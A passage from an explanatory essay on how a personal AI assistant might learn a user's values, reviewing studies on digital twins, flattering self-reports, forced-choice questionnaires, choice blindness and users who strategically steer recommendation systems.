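The "demographics" input included political party and ideology as well as age, gender and race, which is a big advantage on a survey with many political questions. The paragraph predicted self-descriptions, facts and behavior slightly better than demographics did, and did worse only on attitudes. Nobody has run the same test with a task like Boyd and colleagues' six minutes of writing about values, followed by Bond and colleagues' warning about incomplete lists.

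The inputs also differed in length. The median prompt, including the test questions, had about 680 tokens (words or parts of words) for the paragraph, 10,600 for the survey answers and 21,200 for the interview. Length alone didn't decide the result, since the interview was twice as long as the survey answers but didn't lead to better predictions.

In an exploratory test, Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview, leaving the equivalent of about 24 minutes of conversation. Agreement on the General Social Survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, and the Big Five correlation from 0.83 to 0.80. The shortened interviews kept 77% of the full interviews' advantage over predicting the most common answer. However, random deletion leaves a little of every topic. Under the script's time limits, an interviewer who stopped after 24 minutes would have covered childhood, family and friends,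 and just started on the neighborhood. A short interview therefore has to move quickly through many subjects.

The surveys had an advantage of their own, because the test questions came from the same survey. The researchers removed only the question being predicted, so the model still had the person's answers to closely related ones. For example, it could use someone's view of sex between young teenagers to predict their view of sex before marriage. An assistant will rarely have an answer that close to the decision it faces.

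Participants also gave the survey data and the test answers in the same sitting, so a passing mood could have affected both. Park and colleagues checked the twins against the answers that people gave two weeks later:

| What the model received | Agreement with answers from the first session | Agreement two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | 59.7% | 59.5% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 60.3% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 67.7% |
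| Interview | 69.4% | 68.5% |
| Both | 72.8% | 70.7% |

The later answers are the better test for an assistant, which has to predict what a user will want. Interviews predicted these answers slightly better than surveys did. The combined data closed 54% of the gap between demographics and retest agreement on the later answers, compared with 65% on the first-session answers.

Surveys may still be the better use of a person's time. The surveys, games and experiments took participants a median of 55 minutes in total, less than half the length of the interview.

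Several of the researchers have a financial interest in the results. Three founded a company that develops AI simulations of people, and a fourth owns part of it. But they designed the study and collected the data before the company existed.

### Posts compared with personality scores

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to building twins from records of what people do, which Park and colleagues didn't do. It studied 125 Facebook users. Four models read each user's posts, typically about 870 words, and filled in a 60-item Big Five questionnaire as that person. In a separate test, the models received the person's actual trait scores instead of the posts.

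Giving the models users' posts didn't consistently improve their predictions. With the posts, GPT-4's average error on openness fell from 0.58 to 0.50 on a five-point scale. But two small models, Gemma and Llama, had an error of only 0.47 without the posts, because their default answers happened to fit most users.

The error also varied widely between people. GPT-4's error on openness was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users, 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the least open quarter. A twin like this would work well for typical users but badly for unusual ones, who have the most to gain from an assistant that adapts to them. Giving the models more of a person's text didn't reliably reduce the error.

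The trait scores worked better than posts, at least for GPT-4. On extraversion and neuroticism, it reproduced high and low scorers more accurately than random draws from the general population would have. The three small models did this much less reliably. The comparison with posts is uneven, however, because the prompt contained the scores the model had to reproduce. The result shows that GPT-4 could turn a score into matching answers, which is much easier than predicting something new.

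All four models are old, and a current one would probably extract more information from the posts. But a designer shouldn't assume that someone's posts can replace a questionnaire.

### Twins in new situations

An assistant will often face decisions unlike anything in its data. Peng and colleagues tested digital twins on such decisions, using a public dataset called Twin-2K-500. More than 2,000 Americans had spent an average of 145 minutes answering 500 questions about their demographics, personality, thinking skills and economic preferences. The researchers gave each person's answers to GPT-4.1 to create a digital twin, then ran 19 new studies on the people and their twins. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share an article or apply for a particular job.

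The twins' answers averaged 75% closeness to the people's own answers, compared with 63% for random answers. The measure gives partial credit for near misses, so the score isn't comparable with the agreement figures in Park and colleagues' study. Twins given only 14 demographic facts did about as well.

The average correlation across people was 0.197. It was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes, so the twins picked up real differences between people, but with a correlation that low, they would rank two random people in the right order only about 56% of the time. The correlation was higher with the 500 answers than with demographics alone. A conventional statistical model would have first needed data from about 180 people in each study to match it.

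In a 2026 paper, the same team described five ways in which twins distort the people they represent. Park and colleagues then checked their own twins for each one:

- **Too little individuality.** Twins stay close to the answers the model gives when it has no information about anyone. Demographic twins agreed with those default answers 75% of the time and with the actual person 61% of the time. With interviews and surveys, the figures were 64% and 73%.
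- **Stereotyping.** Twins answer like a typical member of the person's demographic group. Those built from the self-written paragraph agreed with the demographic prediction 75% of the time and with the person 60% of the time. Interviews and surveys together reversed this, to 69% and 73%, but neither was enough alone.
- **Unequal accuracy.** Twins predict some groups better than others. With demographic data, the largest gap between education levels was 6.9 percentage points. Interviews and surveys cut it to 2.7, although the gap by religious attendance rose from 2.7 to 3.9.
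- **Built-in leanings.** Twins are, for example, more favorable toward other people and technology than real respondents are. Interviews and surveys roughly halved the average error in the twins' mean answers, from 0.31 to 0.16 standard deviations.
- **Excessive rationality.** Twins choose what pays best more often than people do. Richer data didn't reduce this overall. Participants put 74% of their money into the shared pool, while twins put in 56%, with or without the interviews and surveys.

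These tests used a different group of people, a newer model and mostly familiar survey questions, so they don't show that the twins in the 19 studies would have improved as much.

Park and colleagues also found that digital twins link people's attitudes too closely to their political ideology, which matters for anyone whose opinions don't fit a party line. The average strength of the correlation between attitudes and ideology was 0.26 for the people themselves, 0.57 for demographic twins, and 0.38 for twins given interviews and surveys. If Wendy is conservative but strongly in favor of protecting forests, her twin is likely to get her view on forests wrong.

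### How much of the individual is left?

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, measured how much digital twins capture of what makes a person different. In four datasets covering more than 400,000 people, they subtracted the average answer to each question from each person's answer, then measured how well the models predicted the difference.

Suppose the average user rates buying local at 4 out of 7, avoiding debt at 5 and trying new restaurants at 5, while Wendy answers 5, 7 and 2. Her differences from the average are +1, +2 and −3. A model that always gave the average answer would be off by an average of only 2 points per question, but it would predict none of these differences.

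The researchers squared the correlation between the real and the predicted differences, which gives the share of individual variation that a model explains. They also compared each model's closeness with that of the average answer:

| Data | Model | Model's closeness | Average answer's closeness | Individual variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 19 new studies | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
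| Survey questions put to the same panel | GPT-4.1 mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| Four political questions from US election surveys | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| 40 studies left out of the model's training | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

In every dataset, giving everyone the average answer was more accurate than using the twins. An earlier version of the paper estimated that the twins explained about 3% of individual variation, based on a weaker set of predictions for the 19 studies. The result also fits Peng and colleagues' average correlation of 0.197, which is about 4% when squared.

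In the survey data, 61% of the individual variation was stable when people answered again about four weeks later. Of that 61%, only 6 percentage points came from a general tendency to give high or low answers, and the other 55 came from people's reactions to particular questions, like Wendy's strong dislike of debt and lack of interest in restaurants. Her earlier answer to the same question would capture more than half of that question-specific part, while the model captured about a tenth.

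These figures seem hard to reconcile with Park and colleagues' results. On survey questions with ordered answers, their best twins had a correlation of 0.64 with people's answers, compared with 0.76 for the retest. Their method of calculating the correlation corrects for coarse answer options and so gives higher values, but that can't explain the whole difference between these results and the figures above.

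When Park and colleagues switched from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5, agreement rose by about 4 percentage points for both demographic twins and interview twins. The interview twins' advantage stayed at about 9 points, so the newer model didn't get noticeably more out of the same transcript.

A more likely explanation is how closely the data matched the questions. Park and colleagues' twins were given a person's views on neighboring survey questions and two hours of talk about politics, money and family. The twins in the 19 studies predicted reactions to new material from general facts about personality and thinking. Ahn and colleagues found the same pattern within one dataset, where the model did far better on ten policy questions than on the rest. In Deng and colleagues' study, interviews about windows and doors, whether adaptive or fixed, did little to help predict reactions to advertisements.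 A person's rating of a similar advertisement helped much more.

The topics a designer asks about may therefore matter more than the choice between a questionnaire and an interview. Wendy's account of her father's bankruptcy should help the assistant predict whether she will accept an installment plan for a laptop. It will probably help little in choosing a birthday present for her brother, so the assistant should ask her about presents too.

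## Answers that flatter the person who gives them

People tend to give answers that make them look good, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. A digital twin that predicted Wendy's answers perfectly would reproduce any such bias in them. If Wendy exaggerates how much she cares about local shops every time someone asks, neither her retest agreement nor the twin's score will reveal it.

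The psychologist Delroy Paulhus divided the bias toward flattering answers into impression management and self-deception. In impression management, people adjust their answers to look good to others. Wendy knows she buys whatever is cheapest but tells the interviewer something nicer. In self-deception, people believe their own flattering answers. Wendy may think of herself as a local shopper because she remembers chatting with the owner of the hardware store and forgets forty online orders.

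An AI system that promises privacy could reduce impression management if the user believes the promise. It can't do much about self-deception, because Wendy may still want to look good to herself. She also has less reason than most people to manage impressions. A job applicant may get the job by exaggerating, while Wendy would end up paying $14 more for toner from across town. Self-deception is therefore probably the bigger problem for a personal assistant, but most of the research is about job applicants and personality tests.

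### How far people can raise their scores

In a typical faking study, people fill in a personality questionnaire twice, once honestly and once while posing as the ideal job candidate. Viswesvaran and Ones combined the results of such studies in 1999. *Faking and the Validity of Personality Tests* (Huber, Kuncel and colleagues, 2021) gives the average score increases in standard deviations. The last column below converts them into percentiles, assuming honest scores follow a bell curve.

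| Trait | Increase when faking | Where an average person ends up among honest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.47 | 68th percentile |
| Extraversion | 0.54 | 71st |
| Openness | 0.76 | 78th |
| Conscientiousness | 0.89 | 81st |
| Emotional stability | 0.93 | 82nd |

These figures show how much people can fake when researchers tell them to, and real applicants fake much less. Birkeland and colleagues compared applicants with non-applicants across 33 studies in *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures*. Applicants scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness and 0.44 higher on emotional stability, but only 0.13 higher on openness and 0.11 higher on extraversion. Faking may not explain all of these gaps, since applicants can differ from non-applicants in other ways.

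For some jobs, such as sales, the gaps were largest on different traits. Applicants apparently work out which traits the employer wants and exaggerate those traits. A user filling in a values questionnaire might likewise guess that a technology company would rather hear about nature and tolerance than about wealth and power. Centering the scores wouldn't correct this, because it only removes a tendency to rate everything high.

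Personality tests seem to work better when less is at stake. Loy, Christiansen and colleagues found in *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low-Stakes and High-Stakes Employment Settings* that the tests predicted consistently better when people took them as employees than as applicants. Using a private assistant is closer to the low-stakes case, so the faking figures are best read as an upper limit on how much its users would fake.

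### Making people choose between two good answers

In a forced-choice test, the user picks which of two or more statements fits them best, so they can't agree with every flattering one. A pair might be "I keep my promises" and "I stay calm under pressure". Both sound good, so someone who wants to impress an employer can't easily tell which to pick and may as well answer honestly.

The method depends on matching the statements in each pair closely on desirability. Huber and colleagues used a test with 100 pairs, each combining statements from two different traits. Each statement had a desirability score from 0 to 1, taken from an earlier faking study. Paired statements could differ in score by at most 0.10 in the strict version of the test and 0.20 in the relaxed version.

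Estimates of how well forced-choice questions prevent faking vary a lot. Cao and Drasgow's meta-analysis, *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* (2019), found that forced-choice scores rose by only 0.06 standard deviations overall when people had a reason to look good. This figure probably makes the format look harder to fake than it is. Much of the data came from one very large study in which the "honest" group took the test alongside a real selection process and may have believed their answers counted. If both groups were faking, the difference between them would be small however easy the test was to fake.

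*Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field* (Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues, 2023) offers a fairer comparison because it includes only studies that used matched versions of a test in both formats. Faking raised rating-scale scores by 0.75 standard deviations and forced-choice scores by 0.41. For the traits most desirable in the situation, the increases were 0.99 and 0.61. Forced choice therefore prevents somewhat less than half of the inflation.

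Lower inflation doesn't guarantee better predictions. In Huber and colleagues' own experiment, with 652 online workers, forced choice substantially reduced inflation but seemed to lead people to fake selectively on traits that matter at work. When people faked, forced-choice scores predicted outcomes no better than ratings did. Faking seemed to make the ratings better at predicting outcomes but worse at measuring personality. This may be because most of the outcomes were also self-reported, and people who exaggerated on the test also exaggerated their performance at work. But Speer and colleagues, who pooled many studies, found that forced-choice scores predicted better under faking, and their result deserves more weight than a single experiment.

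### What forced choice costs

Forced choice makes it harder to compare people. Suppose Wendy and Marcus care equally about safety. Each chooses between safety and excitement, then safety and tradition, then safety and wealth. Wendy picks safety all three times, so her safety score is 3. Marcus cares even more about excitement and wealth, so he picks safety only once and scores 1.

Researchers call such scores ipsative, meaning that a person's score on one scale depends on their scores on the others. In the extreme case, everyone's scores add up to the same total. If there are *k* scales and their scores vary equally, the average correlation between scales must then be

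−1 / (k − 1)

The average correlation between scales is −0.25 for five personality traits and about −0.11 for ten values. The arithmetic of the scoring makes these correlations negative even if people who are high on one scale really tend to be high on the others.

Chawota, Speer and colleagues (2026), in *It's All Relative*, measured the problem in 49 samples of people who had taken matched tests in both formats. Most forced-choice tests were only partly ipsative. But pairing equally desirable statements, which makes a test hard to fake, also made the scores more ipsative. More ipsative tests resisted faking better but measured the traits less well. Scoring with item response theory reduced the dependence between scores, but removed it only when some of the pairs were unequal in desirability. A designer therefore has to accept either some faking or some distortion in comparisons between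 people.

An employer ranking applicants needs those comparisons more than an assistant does. Wendy's assistant mostly has to know which values she would give up for others, and a choice between two values shows that directly. The best–worst lists that can follow a values questionnaire are a kind of forced choice. To make it harder for people to flatter themselves, the designer should group values that people find about equally admirable. A list that includes both caring for family and power over people reveals little, because nearly everyone will pick caring whether or not it guides what they do.

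Forced choice also doesn't correct the honest mistakes people make about themselves, which matters for an assistant. It hinders people who are trying to look good by hiding which answer looks better. If Wendy believes she is a more loyal local shopper than she is, she will still pick the wrong statement.

### Flattery by omission

In a free-text description, people can flatter themselves without writing anything false. Wendy's four sentences may all be true, but she mentioned family and waste and left out that she enjoys finding a bargain and would like a nicer car than her sister-in-law's. A questionnaire would at least make her rate how similar she is to a woman who wants to be wealthy. In a text box she can skip wealth altogether, and the assistant can't tell whether she forgot it, doesn't care about it or would rather not say.

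Warning users that most people leave out half of what matters to them helps those who forget things, but probably not those who are embarrassed to mention them. Asking for an example may do more. "When did you last pay extra to buy from a local shop?" is harder to answer flatteringly than "Do you like local shops?" because the user has to think of an occasion. Users who can't think of one may notice the gap between what they say they value and what they do.

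### Talking to a person or a machine

Interviews give people more chances to adjust an answer to the listener. *Tell me sweet little lies* (Buehl, Melchers and colleagues, 2018) cites estimates that over 90% of undergraduate job candidates fake at least a little in interviews. But those candidates want something from the listener, and a user talking to an assistant usually doesn't.

People may answer a machine more frankly because they don't worry about what it thinks of them. The best-known test is a 2014 study led by Gale Lucas at the University of Southern California. Hatmaker's *Study shows you're more honest with a virtual doctor* reports that 239 adults came to a lab for a simulated health appointment with a virtual human, an animated on-screen interviewer. The researchers told some of them that they were talking only to a computer. According to Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That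 to My Doctor. But to a Computer?*, these participants disclosed more and were less afraid of disclosing. The researchers credited "the sense that no one is observing or judging".

*It's Only a Computer*, a companion paper by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, independently varied whether a person or a program ran the character and whether participants believed it was run by a person or a program. People who believed they were talking to a computer reported less impression management, even when a person ran the character. Who actually ran it affected only how usable participants found the system.

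So Wendy's candor will depend on who she thinks will read her answers. Telling her that nobody will read them may well work, but it would be a lie if the company's staff review transcripts. She might also reasonably be more guarded with an assistant than people were with the 2014 character, which interviewed them once, about their health. An assistant keeps her answers, brings them up months later, and may belong to a company that sells advertising.

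Recent experiments with language models bear on this only indirectly. Participants in Deng and colleagues' study felt no less comfortable with an AI interviewer than with fixed questions, but comfort doesn't prove honesty. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) had 520 people discuss a real decision they were unsure about, such as whether to ask for a raise. Their partner was always a language model, but some people thought it was another participant. People asked for a verdict, a decision or a ready-made message in 20.0% of their messages when they thought their partner was an AI, and 11.1% when they thought it was human.

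People may find it embarrassing to ask a stranger what to do with their lives. In another of Cheng and colleagues' studies, 58% of participants said they took personal questions to AI partly because it felt less judgmental than a person. But the researchers had instructed the "human" partner to behave differently, so that partner's replies may explain some of the gap. People who ask a machine for advice more freely also won't necessarily tell it the truth about themselves.

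### Behavior under observation

People can also change their behavior to look good. If the assistant tells Wendy it is learning how much she cares about local shops, she may buy locally for three weeks and then return to the online retailer. Her orders from before she installed the assistant are more reliable evidence, as are later orders, once she has stopped thinking about it. Some users go further and deliberately steer what a system learns, which raises separate problems.

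A behavioral record that a user volunteers is also partly a self-description, because people choose what to hand over. Cheng and colleagues looked for Americans who used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters and would let a privacy-protecting tool analyze their full chat history. Of 139 people who qualified, 52 completed the study. Downloading the history took effort and sometimes days, so embarrassment can't explain all the dropouts, but people with something to hide could easily drop out. Those who stayed could also have removed conversations before uploading them.

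### Detecting flattering answers

One traditional check is a desirability scale, a set of statements too good to be true of almost anyone, such as "I have never been envious". Someone who agrees with many of them is probably exaggerating elsewhere too. The researcher can then discard the person's answers or lower their other scores. Paulhus developed a questionnaire with separate scores for impression management and self-deception.

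Such scales have two serious weaknesses. They count people who really are unusually honest or even-tempered as liars, and they don't show which of an exaggerator's answers to change, or by how much. Huber and colleagues describe a 1999 study by Ellingson and colleagues in which faked scores correlated only modestly with the same people's honest scores, and correcting for desirability didn't bring the two significantly closer. But the people in that study were told to fake, and they did it so thoroughly that their answers contained little real information to recover. Milder flattery might be easier to correct. Still, if an assistant lowered Wendy's kindness score because she claimed never to be late, it would be hard to defend that decision to her.

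Reports from people who know the user look more promising. Huber and colleagues cite two meta-analyses in which other people's descriptions of someone's personality predicted outcomes substantially better than the person's own, and suggest that less distortion may be part of the reason. Wendy's brother could say whether she is careful with money, and he has no need to protect her self-image. But he sees her more at family dinners than at work, loyalty may bias his answers, and he knows what she does better than why she does it. Few users would want an assistant to secretly interview their relatives, so this check works best when the user suggests whom to ask and agrees to the questions.

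A designer can also compare what people say with what they do. People forget things and misread questions, so a gap alone doesn't show flattery. But if those were the only causes, the errors should make people look better about as often as worse.

The chat histories that Cheng and colleagues collected allow such a test. Before uploading them, the 52 participants ranked how often they had used AI in eight ways over the past six months. Four amounted to letting the AI do the thinking, such as having it decide what to do, while the other four left the thinking to the user, such as having the AI map out options. A language model then sorted the participants' 140,834 messages into the same categories.

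| Type of error | Handing over the thinking | Keeping the thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked among the person's top three uses, but really in the bottom three | 12% | 40% |
| Really among the top three uses, but ranked in the bottom three or not reported | 49% | 19% |

People mostly overstated the uses that made them look thoughtful and understated the ones that made them look dependent. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent use. The researchers found the same pattern when they counted only the past six months of messages.

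Participants may have been flattering themselves, but they may also have forgotten some uses, since an hour spent weighing a job offer is easier to remember than typing "which one should I get?". They may also have understood the categories differently from how the model applied them. Most seemed surprised by their results (one said, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!"), which suggests that they hadn't been lying to the researchers.

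Wendy's assistant could run the same check on several of her claims at once. If she overstates how often she shops locally, answers email promptly and reads long articles, and none of her errors make her look worse, self-flattery becomes a better explanation than a shop that ran out of toner. The check shows that her behavior falls short of her description, but not which one the assistant should follow.

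### Is an idealized answer an error?

Wendy's statement "I like to buy from local shops" is wrong as a prediction of what she will buy, and an assistant that acts on it will spend her money in ways she wouldn't. Stating an ideal is free, so people can easily claim more ideals than they would spend money on. The ideal may not even be her own, since she may have written what her sister-in-law would approve of or what she thought a decent person would say. She may also have good reasons for choosing the cheaper toner every time, and an assistant that kept holding her to the nicer answer would scold her and make her spend more than she wants to.

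On the other hand, an assistant that learns only from what Wendy does will help her keep doing it, including putting off the supplier. Someone who writes "I eat healthily" while ordering pizza three times a week may be describing the person they hope the assistant will serve, so what looks like bias in a survey may be an instruction to the assistant. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, the reflective self writes the description and the impulsive self places some of the orders.

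The 52 people who saw an analysis of their own chats give this argument some support. Asking AI to decide for them was their most common personal use overall. Yet when Cheng and colleagues asked how they would like AI to respond to personal questions, only 6 leaned toward being told what to do, while 22 leaned toward help in reaching their own conclusion and 24 wanted an equal balance. Asked an open question about what they would change, 19 said they intended to hand over less of their thinking. An assistant trained on their histories would have learned to make more of their decisions, which few of them said they wanted.

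But those stated wishes could also be flattering answers. The participants had just seen their chats divided into "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", and few people would admit to preferring the first. The researchers didn't check whether the participants later changed their habits.

Cheng and colleagues therefore ran another experiment that measured choices instead of wishes. They retrained four small open models to give fewer verdicts and more help with thinking. Then 198 people each saw ten questions with two replies per question, one from the original model and one from the retrained version. About half picked the reply they preferred. The others imagined that they wanted to think the situation through and interpret it for themselves, and picked the reply that better suited that aim.

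| Instruction | Chose the less directive reply |
|---|---|
| Pick the reply you prefer | 46% |
| Pick the reply you would prefer for working it out yourself | 53.1% |

People slightly preferred being told the answer. Thinking about self-discovery shifted choices by about 7.5 percentage points, with a margin of error from 2 to 13. This cancelled the preference but did not clearly reverse it, since the 53.1% is statistically indistinguishable from an even split.

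The result is hard to interpret as a contest between the actual and the ideal self. The researchers assigned the aim, so the result doesn't show how many people hold it, and participants judged replies to other people's questions, with nothing at stake for themselves. The retrained models may also have given worse replies in other ways, since an automatic quality rating fell most for the models that had become least directive. The experiment does show that people judge the same pair of replies differently depending on which purpose they have in mind, so a thumbs-up is a poor guide to what someone wants in the long run.

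Wendy's assistant can avoid some of this by asking her both what she usually does and what she would like to do. It should store the answers separately and ask how much the second is worth to her. "Local, if it costs no more than $5 extra" is an ideal she can act on and revise. If she won't put any price on it, the assistant can keep buying the cheap toner without concluding that she lied.

Wendy can also say which kind of help she wants for which decisions. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, a short note in the prompt saying that the user wanted to figure the matter out themselves made every model less likely to give a verdict. When the models had to infer the user's aim, the large commercial ones inferred in about half of cases that the user wanted a quick answer. That is a reasonable inference when Wendy needs toner, but a bad one when she asks whether her father should move into a care home.

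## How questions, incentives and the AI itself can change the answers

A profile can be wrong even if the user isn't trying to look good. The designer's questions can bias the answers, and users can steer what a system learns so that it treats them better. A system that learns from users' approval can also end up changing the users.

| Source of the distortion | Most exposed input | How it shows |
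|---|---|---|
| The design of the question | Adaptive interview | Answers change with the order, wording or default |
| The user's own interest | Behavioral record | Behavior changes when users learn what the system tracks |
| The system that learns | Behavioral record, especially ratings of the assistant | Approval rises, but users are no better off by any other measure |

Questionnaires can have bad questions too, but everybody sees the same ones, so a designer can test two versions and compare the answers. An AI interviewer might word a question neutrally for one user and then ask another, "You'd rather avoid debt, wouldn't you?" It should therefore store each question with its answer, and use fixed wording for the few questions that matter most.

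### Order, wording and defaults

People often don't notice what influences their answers. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position as a reason.

Showing the options in random order removes this bias from a survey's averages but not from Wendy's own profile, because she sees only one order. For an important question, the assistant can ask again a few weeks later with the options reversed. If she picks whichever option is last both times, her answer is weak evidence of her values.

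Some reported order effects have been hard to replicate. In 2012, Paxton, Unger and Greene reported that people who solved a few trick puzzles before reading moral dilemmas were more willing to sacrifice one person to save many. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, a page in a catalog of replications, lists two failed attempts to repeat the study. A write-up of another attempt, *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene*, adds that a 2014 study by Paxton and colleagues found the effect again with a different dilemma. A designer should test the order of the actual questions instead of relying on published effects.

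The format of a question can also reverse an answer. *Moral preference reversals* reports this effect across six studies with a total of 719 people. When people judged two acts separately, they rated directly killing one person to save many as worse than indirectly killing one person to save a few. When they judged the acts together, they rated the indirect killing as worse. The assistant should therefore ask Wendy about local shops and low prices in a single question.

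Defaults can greatly change people's answers. In an online experiment that Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein published in 2003, 42% of people agreed to be organ donors when they had to opt in, and 82% did when they had to opt out. Without any default, 79% agreed. A settings page with a slider already halfway between "price" and "quality" creates the same problem on a smaller scale. If Wendy leaves the slider alone, she may want a balance, or she may not have looked at it. The assistant should record an untouched default as no answer.

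### Choice blindness

The AttriFy study suggested that people approve descriptions of what they want without checking them closely. Research on choice blindness, people's failure to notice when someone swaps their choice for another, suggests they may even approve the opposite of what they said.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, while the others rated statements on issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime and terrorism.

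The researchers used a trick from stage magic to reverse the meaning of some survey answers. They lightly glued a paper slip over some of the statements on the first page. When participants turned the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed statements with the opposite meaning. The participants' ratings stayed the same, so someone who had agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor email now seemed to agree that it should be allowed to. The researchers then asked participants to read aloud and explain three answers, two of which had been reversed.

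People corrected only 47% of the reversed answers, even counting those who said afterwards that something had felt wrong, and 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal. Independent raters read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers. By their unanimous judgment, 53% of participants had argued clearly for the opposite of their own view at least once.

The answers people failed to correct were, on average, 2.2 points away from the neutral midpoint, and even at the two ends of the scale, 31% of reversals went unnoticed. People who said they held strong moral opinions were no more likely to notice. These results make it less likely that people missed the reversals because they didn't care much about the statements. Politeness also seems a less likely explanation, because the researchers told people they wouldn't judge their opinions and, in the debriefing,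 gave them several chances to say they had noticed something.

Other studies have found the same thing. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered voters' answers to a political survey during a Swedish election campaign. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, adapted that study for Argentina, once on the street and once online. Wu had 50 people choose the better of two AI answers and justify the choice, but sometimes presented the rejected answer as the one they had picked.

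| Study | What the researchers altered | Changes people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Hall and colleagues, 2012 | Moral opinions | 47% |
| Hall and colleagues, 2013 | Political opinions, Sweden | At most 22% |
| Rieznik and colleagues, street | Political opinions, Argentina | 40% |
| Rieznik and colleagues, online | Political opinions, Argentina | 45% |
| Wu | Choices between AI answers | 9% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable. In the online study, the researchers always moved the altered answer just across the midpoint, to 40 or 60 on a 100-point scale, which is easier to miss than a full reversal. They also counted any wish to change an altered answer as noticing. Wu's participants had no personal stake in the texts they compared.

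Evidence that the swaps change what people do next is less consistent. The Swedish election study found that voting intentions shifted. In the Argentine street study, nobody who had named a candidate switched. Online, 5% changed their intention, compared with 3.9% of people whose answers had not been altered, a difference that could be due to chance. *Depolarizing American voters* found that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to rival candidates, at least for the moment.

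Suppose Wendy's assistant writes 20 statements about her, and four are the opposite of the truth. If she catches 47% of the errors, about two will remain, and the assistant will treat them as confirmed. She may catch more, since she knows an AI wrote the profile and expects mistakes, whereas the people in the park thought they were reading their own answers. She may also catch fewer if she skims it.

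The assistant could instead ask Wendy to answer a question before it shows her its own guess, and ask how sure she is. In the Argentine online study, people were less confident in altered answers even when they accepted them, so the assistant should ask another question when she approves a line with low confidence. A company could also include a few false statements, if it tells users beforehand. If Wendy approves a false line such as "enjoys taking financial risks", her approval of the other lines is little evidence that they are accurate.

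Errors of this kind are also hard to spot in training data. Wu took people's choices between AI answers, swapped some of them, and trained reward models on the result. With 10% swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points in the smaller model, too little to alarm most developers. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved only when between a sixth and a third of the choices were swapped, depending on the model.

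### Already on your mind?

A user can also sincerely approve of something they hadn't thought of until the system offered it. In *Elicitive User Interfaces*, Kim, Min and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens when an AI builds a custom app, such as a planner or a study guide. Their system marked parts of the screen where the user might want something different, for example by offering another layout. Twelve people each used it for three tasks and responded to 139 of the 330 marks they saw.

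For each mark, participants said whether the preference had already been on their mind or came from seeing the mark. They rated 169 preferences and said 63% came from seeing the mark. One participant said that without the alternatives, "I would probably have been satisfied and just used it".

The study doesn't show whether the marks helped people discover what they wanted or gave them new wants. Participants may also have misjudged the source of their preferences, as people did with the stockings. And people acquire a new preference about a screen layout more easily than a new view on debt. Still, asking this question takes one extra tap. The assistant could then store suggested preferences separately, like ticks on a checklist, and look for further evidence before acting on them in an expensive decision.

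### Users who steer the system

People who know that a system learns from their clicks have a reason to click differently. Someone who does this to train a video feed usually wants the same thing as the company, a feed they enjoy, whereas a job applicant who fakes answers on a questionnaire wants to mislead the employer.

*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) models the interaction between a platform and its user as a repeated game. The platform announces how it will turn behavior into recommendations, and the user then decides how to behave. A naive user clicks on whatever they like at the moment, while a strategic user considers how each click will affect later recommendations.

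In their example, the platform recognizes only three kinds of user: people who watch horror, people who watch comedy, and people who watch both. Suppose that Wendy's video site sorts people in the same way by cooking and celebrity news. She enjoys 80% of the cooking videos and 10% of the celebrity clips. A single click on a celebrity clip rules out "cooking only", so her behavior determines her feed as follows:

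| What she clicks on | What the site concludes | What it shows her | Videos she enjoys, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything she likes | She likes both | Half cooking, half celebrities | 45 |
| Only cooking videos she likes | She likes only cooking | Almost all cooking | About 80 |

Wendy does better by ignoring the occasional celebrity clip she would have enjoyed. The platform also benefits, because she clicks more often. Cen and colleagues prove that in their example, the platform never does worse with a strategic user than with a naive one, as long as the algorithm stays the same.

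The data can mislead the company when it is used for something else. The company's records wrongly indicate that Wendy never likes celebrity clips, so if it switches to recommending videos one at a time, it will leave out the few she would have enjoyed. An assistant that buys her click history from the video site would have the same problem. Cen and colleagues also show that giving the platform a more detailed set of user types, which normally improves its results, can make them worse.

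The model assumes that users know exactly how the algorithm works, while real users guess. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) makes a similar assumption but examines how people with minority tastes fare. On a music service, for example, a small group of folk fans might also like most chart hits. If they play the hits, the service may classify them as mainstream listeners and stop offering folk. So they skip hits they would enjoy and play every folk song, including ones they dislike. The service then infers that folk fans love all folk music. Each fan would be at least as well off if the whole group behaved honestly, but no fan can bring that about alone.

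Haupt and colleagues also surveyed 100 American TikTok users, and about 60% said they did things to shape their future feed. One wrote that they liked animal videos and comedy to get away from darker content. Others described hiding interests they didn't want reflected in the feed.

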